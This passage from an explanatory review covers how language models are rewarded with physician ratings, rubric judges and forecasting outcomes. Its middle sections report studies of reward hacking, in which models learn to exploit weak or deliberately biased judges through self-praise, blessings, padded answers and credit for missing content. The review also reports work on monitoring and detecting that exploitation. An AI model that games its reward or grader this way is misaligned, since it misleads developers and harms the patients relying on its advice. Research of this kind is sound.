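The language model also saw only the worker's note. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the worker's account of symptoms and findings with the physician's, while keeping the worker's plan. With the physician's account, the model made more recommendations about laboratory tests that would bring the plan closer to the physician's (0.47 per patient, up from 0.37) and fewer that would move it further away (0.42, down from 0.49). Its recommendations about prescriptions and care instructions did not measurably improve. Missing information therefore explains some of the poor feedback, but much of it had other causes.

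Missing information also doesn't fully explain the academics' ratings, because they read the on-site physician's note and all the test results as well. When the team reviewed the cases, the disagreement seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled hypertension, and the note includes a blood pressure reading.

In one example of the feedback, the patient had a painful leg and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the worker planned to prescribe naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The model advised measuring her blood pressure again and, if it was still high, treating it before giving naproxen, although the model's instructions had called hypertension a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. An academic reviewer might value this advice for lowering the patient's risk of a stroke years later. A physician who had met her might doubt that she would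 keep taking the tablets, or think that the advice did little for her leg. The academics may have understood long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have understood their patients better. Researchers would have to follow such patients for years to find out who was right.

The team also had GPT-5, another OpenAI model, rate the plans for harm. It found short-term harm in 96% of unassisted plans, compared with 52% for the on-site physicians, but feedback lowered GPT-5's figure by only 1.1 percentage points. GPT-5 also worked only from text, so rating from text does not always lead a rater to prefer the assisted plan.

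Hostility to AI doesn't explain the on-site ratings either. When physicians guessed which plan had followed the feedback, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to give higher ratings to the plan they believed was assisted. This could have made the feedback look better than it was, although some physicians may instead have assumed that the plan they thought was better was the assisted one.

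### What the laboratory tests found

Because the research staff offered tests to everyone with relevant symptoms, the team could count cases that neither the worker nor the physician had suspected. This largely avoids the selective-labels problem. If the team had relied on tests ordered by the physicians, it would have found only 4 of the 49 cases of anemia. The table shows how many of the patients with each condition had a test in each plan:

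| Condition | Patients with the condition | Worker before feedback | Worker after feedback | On-site physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 of 575 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 of 354 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anemia | 49 of 449 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Patients without relevant symptoms count as not having the condition, and the figures exclude patients who refused a test or missed it for another reason.

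Feedback lowered the number of malaria tests for patients without malaria from 300 to 278, but the physicians ordered only 129. For the other two conditions, feedback mostly added tests for people who did not need them. The number of anemia tests with a known result rose by 24, and only one of the additional tests found a case. Testing 24 randomly chosen adults from the same group would have found two or three. Before feedback, patients got the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions in 7.4% of cases, counting both missed and unnecessary treatment. Feedback did not change this share significantly.

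The workers missed one malaria case only after feedback. The model had advised confirming that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug, so the model was not at fault.

### Which recommendations the workers followed

The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. GPT-5 classified 53% of these as changes that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as changes that would have moved it further away. The rest had no clear direction. Workers followed 34% of all recommendations. They followed 37% of those that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away, so their judgement did little to separate good advice from bad.

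The workers chose better among recommendations for care instructions, such as what to do at home, following 34% of the helpful ones and 11% of the unhelpful ones. For every 100 patients, they adopted about 43 changes to prescriptions and laboratory tests that moved a plan closer to the physician's and 37 that moved one further away. These changes nearly cancelled out, which explains how workers could revise more than half of their prescriptions without getting much closer to the physicians' plans.

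Acceptance would be a poor reward, even though the software can record it immediately and at no cost. Unhelpful recommendations would receive almost as much reward as helpful ones, and the easiest way to raise the reward would be to recommend whatever workers already tend to accept. Satisfaction would be no better, since it was high in 95% of visits.

### What a model would learn from each yardstick

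The advice about the painful leg could earn very different rewards from the two groups of raters. Academic reviewers would probably reward it, and a model trained on their ratings would learn to bring up blood pressure and other long-term risks more often, which could help patients who followed the advice. On-site physicians might give the advice little credit, so a model trained on their ratings would concentrate on the complaint that brought the patient in. These physicians also judged the two plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, so about half of the comparisons would not teach the model to prefer either plan.

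A reward for matching the physician's plan would penalize the advice if the physician had not treated the blood pressure, even if that was a mistake. It would also penalize choosing a different drug that works equally well, unless the developer had grouped equivalent drugs together, as the team did. A model trained this way would learn the physicians' habits, including rarely testing for anemia. The physicians' ratings are less exposed to this problem because they saw the extra test results and updated their own plans before rating the workers' plans.

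The laboratory tests would give the advice about blood pressure no reward at all. Even for the three conditions they cover, a developer has to decide how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary test. Suppose the reward loses 1 point for each test on a patient without the condition and $w$ points for each missed case. If a patient has the condition with probability $p$, recommending a test gives the higher expected reward when

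$$w > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In Kano, this threshold was about 8 for anemia and 37 for malaria. With $w$ set at 20, a model that could not distinguish between patients would learn to recommend an anemia test for every adult and never recommend a malaria test. If more than about 5% of patients had malaria, as might happen in the rainy season, the same reward would lead the model to recommend malaria tests for everyone too.

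### Limits of the study

The workers might behave differently in ordinary practice. In the study, they knew that researchers were watching and that nobody would carry out their plans. Patients could not press them for drugs, and the workers had no reason to prescribe more to increase the clinic's income. Sautmann and colleagues add that these workers were better trained than average and that the study took place outside malaria season. The workers would normally have referred the patient to a physician in 77% of visits, so many cases were harder than those they usually manage alone.

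The on-site physicians are also an imperfect standard. The academics reported serious errors in the physicians' care for only 2 of the 59 patients, but the physicians had ordered malaria tests for just 9 of the 15 patients with malaria. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. Two clinics and one model from 2024 are a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion. Raters may well still disagree about a newer model, because better feedback would not give a reviewer any more information about the patient.

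### When notes are enough, and how to check the raters

Reviewing notes is enough when the note contains everything that determines whether the advice is right. A reviewer can see that a dose is too high for a child's weight, that naproxen is risky for someone with very high blood pressure, or that a plan includes a malaria drug but no malaria test. But she can't tell from the note whether a cough sounded serious, whether the worker forgot to ask about bleeding, or whether the patient can afford the tablets. Developers can test whether this missing information matters by having some raters examine a random sample of the patients while others read only the notes. If both groups prefer the same advice, developers can use the cheaper note reviews for the remaining cases.

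When the groups disagree, quick tests can help decide which to trust. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) proposed in their registered analysis plan to compare both groups' harm ratings with the treatment errors revealed by the tests. The 2026 paper does not report this comparison, which would also have been a weak check because both groups saw the test results before giving their ratings.

A better check would withhold the test results until the raters finish. For example, if 40 plans leave a patient's anemia untreated, a good rater should rate most of them as harmful and rarely object when a patient without anemia gets no iron. Raters could still see the results for the other patients, which should make their ratings more accurate. The tests the Kano team used cost about 50 cents each and gave results within a day or two, so a developer could repeat the check each time it recruits new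 raters. A rater who does well on anemia may still be wrong about hypertension, for which no quick test can show whether treatment will help.

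## Physician-written rubrics as rewards

Having physicians rate plans one at a time, as the Kano study did, is far too slow for training. A run with 20,000 medical questions and 16 answers to each would need 320,000 new ratings on every pass, because the model's answers change. With rubrics, physicians write down in advance what a good answer to each case should contain and avoid. A second language model, the judge, checks every new answer against this rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

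### HealthBench

The best-known physician-written rubrics come from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing language models. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and how well the answer follows instructions.

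Each criterion in a rubric adds or subtracts points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Suppose a man asks about chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 8 for suggesting he could wait until morning. An answer that says he could either call an ambulance or wait until morning, and doesn't ask when the pain began, earns 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%.

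*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. About 70% of the criteria described content to include and 30% content to avoid. Physicians had written 85% of the criteria, each for one particular conversation. The rest were consensus criteria, drawn from a set of 34 general requirements that apply to many conversations.

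### How well the judge agrees with physicians

OpenAI's judge is its own model GPT-4.1. To check it, physicians decided whether answers met the consensus criteria, usually two for each pair of answer and criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The observed rate corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4, somewhat better than the agreement on errors in the Nairobi notes.

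HealthBench measures the judge's agreement with physicians by macro-F1, which averages one score for criteria that physicians marked as met and another for criteria they marked as not met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but score only about 0.44. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

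On the consensus criteria, the judge is about as reliable as a typical physician. This comparison did not cover the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. There are far more of these criteria, and they often require more specific medical knowledge.

Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. More complete cases might therefore produce more consistent grades, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Disagreement over borderline answers is a particular problem for training because the update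 depends on differences between answers to the same question, and those answers are often similar.

### From rubric to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models. One version of their reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. An answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the pitfall.

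With one criterion of each kind, the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that misses only the important criterion scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. If the model's answers to the same question average 0.60, the update makes this answer more likely.

A weighted sum also lets minor criteria make up for a major one. An answer that misses only the essential item scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66, while one that meets only the essential and important items scores 0.59. If the essential item is sending the patient to hospital, training will favour the answer that omits this.

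The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not physicians, wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood. An essential criterion requires about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours because that is the dose in the reference answer, so if the reference answer were wrong, the model would learn the wrong dose.

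The best version did not use the fixed weights. It gave the judge all the criteria, labelled by importance, and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, this produced scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on marks that the judge gave without a rubric. In a further experiment, the team trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
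|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly improved on the judge's mark alone. But showing the judge a reference answer produced most of that improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. The importance labels didn't help, since a model trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them.

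In the paper's main comparison, the same small judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards and graded the tests, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. Gunjal and colleagues also report a relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which largely avoid this problem because they have known answers.

### Reusable criteria

Writing a rubric for every case is expensive. Yang and colleagues at Optum AI condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the recorded facts. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and domain experts corrected the groups. For each question, a language model selects the criteria that apply. The reward adds 1 for each desirable criterion the answer meets, subtracts 1 for each undesirable one, and divides the total by the number of criteria selected.

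The team tested the trained models on the original physician-written criteria, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Health-SCORE worked better as a reward than a general instruction to be helpful, a fixed list of five broad qualities, or rubrics that a model wrote for each question. It was competitive with the physicians' case-specific criteria. The selection step raised scores on health-data tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with selection and 0.051 when the team applied all 29 criteria to every question. Qwen3-32B scored 0.416 with selection and 0.279 without it.

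All selected criteria count equally in Health-SCORE, so inventing a laboratory result may cost no more than a badly organised note.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, developed a larger reusable set called RubricsTree. Experts led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real user queries and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. Verdicts based on RubricsTree agreed well with those of a separate panel of six experts (a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing industry method). Used as a training reward, RubricsTree raised the HealthBench scores of Qwen models by up to 66.7% in relative terms.

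### Training against a weak judge

A judge that makes few errors on ordinary answers can make many more on answers from a model trained to satisfy it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. Their team at Scale AI included several researchers who had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, using either a weak or a strong judge.

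To evaluate the judges, the team compared them with a panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92.1%.

Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, so most of what the model seemed to be learning by the end was not real improvement, according to the panel. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

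HealthBench scores showed the same difference. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge kept improving and reached 0.316.

The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required symptoms, when it only implied a required claim, or when it made a related statement instead of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

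A stronger judge therefore removes much of the problem, but it costs much more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training with a weak judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the weak judge's scores kept rising until the end or close to it. Stopping when the gap is smallest would preserve most of the real gain, but a stronger judge achieves more.

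### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases one at a time. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a specific format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, including three on HealthBench:

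| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so training with the self-praise bonus lowered its score. Models exploited a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. Early training then reinforced that feature along with the good answers, before the model began to exploit the bonus.

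The team also built a program that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began, without information about which bias the researchers had planted. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. The program doesn't repair the reward, but a developer could use its estimate to decide which earlier version of the model to keep. Accidental biases may be harder to detect than a deliberate bonus of 0.5.

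### Credit for missing content

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a more basic error by judges, which they call "vacuous credit". In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The answer mentions only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

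To measure how often judges give credit when the required content is missing, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything the relevant criterion required and left the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the original, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. As a control, GPT-5.5 removed generic statements instead and left the required content. GPT-4o-mini then still gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing generic statements.

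A single error of this kind can reverse an update. In the four-item example, an answer might score 0.76 only because the judge wrongly credited the essential item. Its correct score is 1.2 out of 2.9, or 0.41. Because the group average is about 0.60, the error causes the update to make the answer more likely when it should make it less likely.

MetaRubric has the judge score each criterion on whether the response meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. During training, it also shifts weight towards kinds of criteria that the model often fails and rewrites vague criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Most experiments add a reward that depends on whether a small separate model can answer factual questions from the response alone.

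The table shows scores out of 100 on the accuracy criteria in HealthBench's hardest conversations:

| Model | Untrained | Standard rubric training | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than standard training. But Dr. GRPO, which changes how the update is calculated and not the rubric, achieved most of that gain and did slightly better than MetaRubric on one model. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so the small differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

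The new checks on content and evidence contributed less than the changes to the rubric. For Qwen3-4B, removing the checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. A new model trained on the finished rubric scored only 9.0, which suggests that the revisions work mainly when they address a model's current mistakes.

### Faults in the rubric

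Even a perfect judge can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

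The likely cause is that these rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to content that should be present and only 8.6% to errors and other things to avoid. An expert can list the facts an answer should mention but not every false statement it might make. A model can therefore raise its score by writing more. During training, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. HealthBench's physician-written criteria have a similar but milder imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on content to include and 22.5% on things to avoid.

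Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding specific negative criteria, changing the weights, or updating the rubric during training, but they did not test these remedies. Their evidence that quality fell also comes from language models, not physicians. Gunjal and colleagues found that judges more reliably preferred practitioner-approved answers to deliberately altered versions when they had a rubric. The two findings are compatible because the altered answers did not come from a model trained to satisfy the rubric. A rubric can help a judge assess ordinary answers and still mislead it about answers from a model trained on that rubric.

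### From rubric scores to patients

A rubric avoids the delay and most of the luck that make outcomes poor rewards. But it rewards only what its writers believe leads to good outcomes. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, cardiologists would probably have awarded points for prescribing the drugs that turned out to increase deaths, and a model trained on their rubric would have recommended them.

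*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the strength of medical evidence, and proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines, which would make each criterion's source easier to check. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object that guidelines are also human summaries, which can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They want developers to train and test medical models on records of actual treatments and their results. Of the general medical models they reviewed, the only ones trained on such data were small and processed sequences of events in health records, not language. However, such records have the same hidden bias as the AI Clinician's data.

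HealthBench's physicians worked only from conversations, much as the academic reviewers in Kano worked from notes. The physicians could at least reward a model for asking about missing information, but they could not learn what the patient would have replied.

HealthBench and the training studies by Gunjal, Yang, Mahmoud, Wang, Fan and their colleagues tested models on rubrics, comparisons between answers, and exam-style questions, but did not follow any patients. The closest evidence on patient outcomes is the 2026 Nairobi trial, where physicians' ratings clearly improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. The physicians in that trial gave general ratings rather than rubric scores.

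A direct test would randomly assign patients to receive advice from one of two versions of a model, one with a higher rubric score. Researchers could keep the trial small by choosing a condition in which the outcome they measure is common. For example, if 40% of migraine patients still had disabling headaches after three months with the lower-scoring version and 35% did with the higher-scoring one, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect the difference. Developers should have trained the higher-scoring version on the rubric, because a link between scores and outcomes in ordinary models might not hold after that training.

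## Forecasting: training on resolved questions

In forecasting, developers have trained language models on actual outcomes instead of a rubric. The model reads a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and answers with a probability. Once the outcome is known, a formula computes a reward from the probability and the outcome, so no physician or judge has to rate the forecast. Questions are also plentiful. Many come from Metaculus, a forecasting site, or Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a bet implies a probability.

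### Scoring a probability

The usual formula is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.25. In general, if the true probability is $q$, the average cost is

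$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The second term comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. A score is strictly proper if reporting the true probability gives a better average score than any other report. The logarithmic score, which gives $\log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't, is also strictly proper but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because a forecast of 0.51 scores the same as one of 0.99 when the event happens.

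On a single question, the better forecast often scores worse. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% scores better than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of predicting whether a die will land on six. The right answer is one in six, but if the die lands on six, that training step gives the highest reward to a forecast of 100%.

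A single outcome can favor the worse forecast, but averaging over many questions corrects this. Suppose the questions are independent and each has a 70% chance of resolving yes. A forecaster who always says 0.9 will score worse on average than one who always says 0.7, and the expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 84 questions. For a forecaster who always says 0.72, this takes about 8,400 questions. Outcomes therefore take much longer to correct small errors than large ones.

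Levy tested whether a small model could learn despite this much luck. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. A problem with the answer 70, for example, had a 70% chance of counting as 100 and a 30% chance of counting as 0. Luck can still decide how a small training run turns out. In one run, the model trained on these random results did nearly as well as a model trained on the true answers. In another run, with different random draws, it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

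Forecasting has one large advantage over lending or medicine, where each case shows the result of only one decision. A model can make many forecasts for the same question, and the outcome is enough to score them all, because the forecasts don't affect it.

### Questions that have already resolved

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking the model about events that have already happened but that it has never read about. If a model's training data ends in June, the developer can ask it in December to forecast July's events and score the forecasts immediately.

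In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, with the negative Brier score as the reward, and later added about 100,000 software-generated questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained only on software-generated questions. They generated 5,120 questions from news articles published before a cutoff date and used a separate language model to look up the answers in later articles. They then trained Qwen3-32B on these questions, with the logarithmic score as the reward.

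Both teams also measured calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the forecasts and the share of events that happened.

| Model and test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
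|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

The improvement on Metaculus is the most persuasive, because people wrote those questions independently of the training method. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, an untrained model about seven times its size, which scored 0.211. However, the untrained Qwen3-32B was poorly calibrated and scored barely better than always answering 50%, so training may have mainly made its forecasts less confident. That is still useful in an adviser, but it is easier to learn than telling likely events from unlikely ones.

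On the Polymarket questions, the market prices scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the market. The trained score combines seven forecasts per question, but this explains little of the gain, since a model trained with a different algorithm scored 0.192. Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every question, and the trained model made $52 on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced close to even. On questions where prices strongly favored one outcome, the model did no better than chance at betting against the market.

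In both studies, software chose the news that the model read. Newer systems also train the model to search. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to look for articles itself and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. Forecasting on several dates produced 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events. The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of test questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher than those in the table because many of the questions have several possible answers and the score adds up the errors on all of them.

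Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's avoidable error into error from missing available evidence and error from drawing the wrong probability from the evidence found. To separate the two, they had the trained and untrained models each read the evidence the other had found. Training had improved both skills. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller searching model on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it made 2.25 searches per forecast instead of 3.8.

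### Questions that are still open

A developer can also ask a model questions that nobody can answer yet, store its forecasts and fill in the rewards later. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. At eight in the evening, it gives the model 500 questions, drawn from 72 websites, that should resolve the next day. The model has to search the web at least once for each question and makes four separate attempts at it. At half past eight the next evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates the negative Brier scores and updates the model.

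The team ran this for eight days on three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model every day and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions on the same day, so that easier news on some days could not be mistaken for progress. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from one copy to the next. Han and colleagues graph these changes but do not list the scores, so the gains are hard to compare with those from resolved questions.

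The main attraction of this method is that the answer cannot leak, because it does not exist yet when the model makes its forecast. But the method works smoothly because the delay is only one day. If the questions took 90 days to resolve, the first update would have to wait three months. With daily updates after that, the system would change the model about 90 times between each forecast and its reward, so the stored forecasts would come from a much older version of the model. The developer would then need to reweight them, as with any old records.

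Answers were also not always available on time. Over five days, the system could not find an average of 35.65% of them at the scheduled hour, and it discarded those questions. Some websites were slow to publish the answers, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Discarding questions about postponed or cancelled events removes a kind of surprise that a forecaster should learn to expect.

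### Drift towards certainty

Training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%, even with a proper scoring rule. In Turtel and colleagues' first version, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. The model's output described it as very unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and then gave a probability of 0%.

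A detail of the algorithm causes much of this. Standard group relative policy optimization subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, so that every question has rewards with the same spread. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model writes two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the forecast of 0.9 earns 0.04 more than the average of the two. If it does not happen, it earns 0.16 less. The average push on 0.9 is

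$$0.7 \times 0.04 - 0.3 \times 0.16 = -0.02$$

so training correctly discourages it. After the division, both differences have size 1, and the average push becomes

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = +0.4$$

so training encourages the overconfident forecast. The heavy penalty for a confident mistake was the only thing holding the forecast down, and the division removes it.

Ye and colleagues derive the general result. With large groups, the standard method pushes the model towards a distorted probability for each possible outcome $k$,

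$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k}$$

where $q(k)$ is the true probability given the evidence and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards if $k$ happens. If the true probability is 70% and the forecasts cluster closely around 0.7, the formula gives a target of about 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target moves to 0.93, and it keeps moving towards 1. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability from one outcome to another.

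A simple fix is to leave out the division. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model then began to mix Chinese into its English and write gibberish. Penalizing such text made it less common. With those penalties and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

Repeating questions during training can also make a model falsely certain. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it could remember the outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, add that forecasting rewards are unusually easy to earn without sound reasoning. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer to a hard mathematics problem, but a forecast of 100% earns the full reward whenever the event happens, whatever reasons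 the model gives. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that merely justifies that outcome.

### Leaked answers

Training on resolved questions depends on the model not knowing the answers. Answers can leak to the model in several ways, and ordinary web search is the worst. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked what Google returns for 393 resolved questions when the search is limited to pages from before a given date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. This happens because publishers update old pages and sidebars link to new stories. A model had a Brier score of 0.24 when it read clean pages and 0.10 when it read pages with strong leaks. That difference is larger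 than any training gain in the table.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A yes could not have been settled before 2026, when she would have reached that age, so a forecaster given the question in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

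Turtel and colleagues guarded against both problems in their test questions. They kept only questions that were due to close by the time they built the dataset, and used another model to find and remove questions with leaked news. They describe no such checks for the training questions. A leak there would reward the model for finding the outcome in the news, which is useless for real forecasts, though it would not inflate the test score.

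The model's training data may also include information from after its stated cutoff date. *Future-as-Label* relies on such a date for Qwen3-32B, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are approximate. Ye and colleagues were more careful and used only forecast dates after their model's public release.

Researchers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff date. Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is not enough on its own. They scored five leading models on questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four of the five still did better on the older questions. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse for events further past it.

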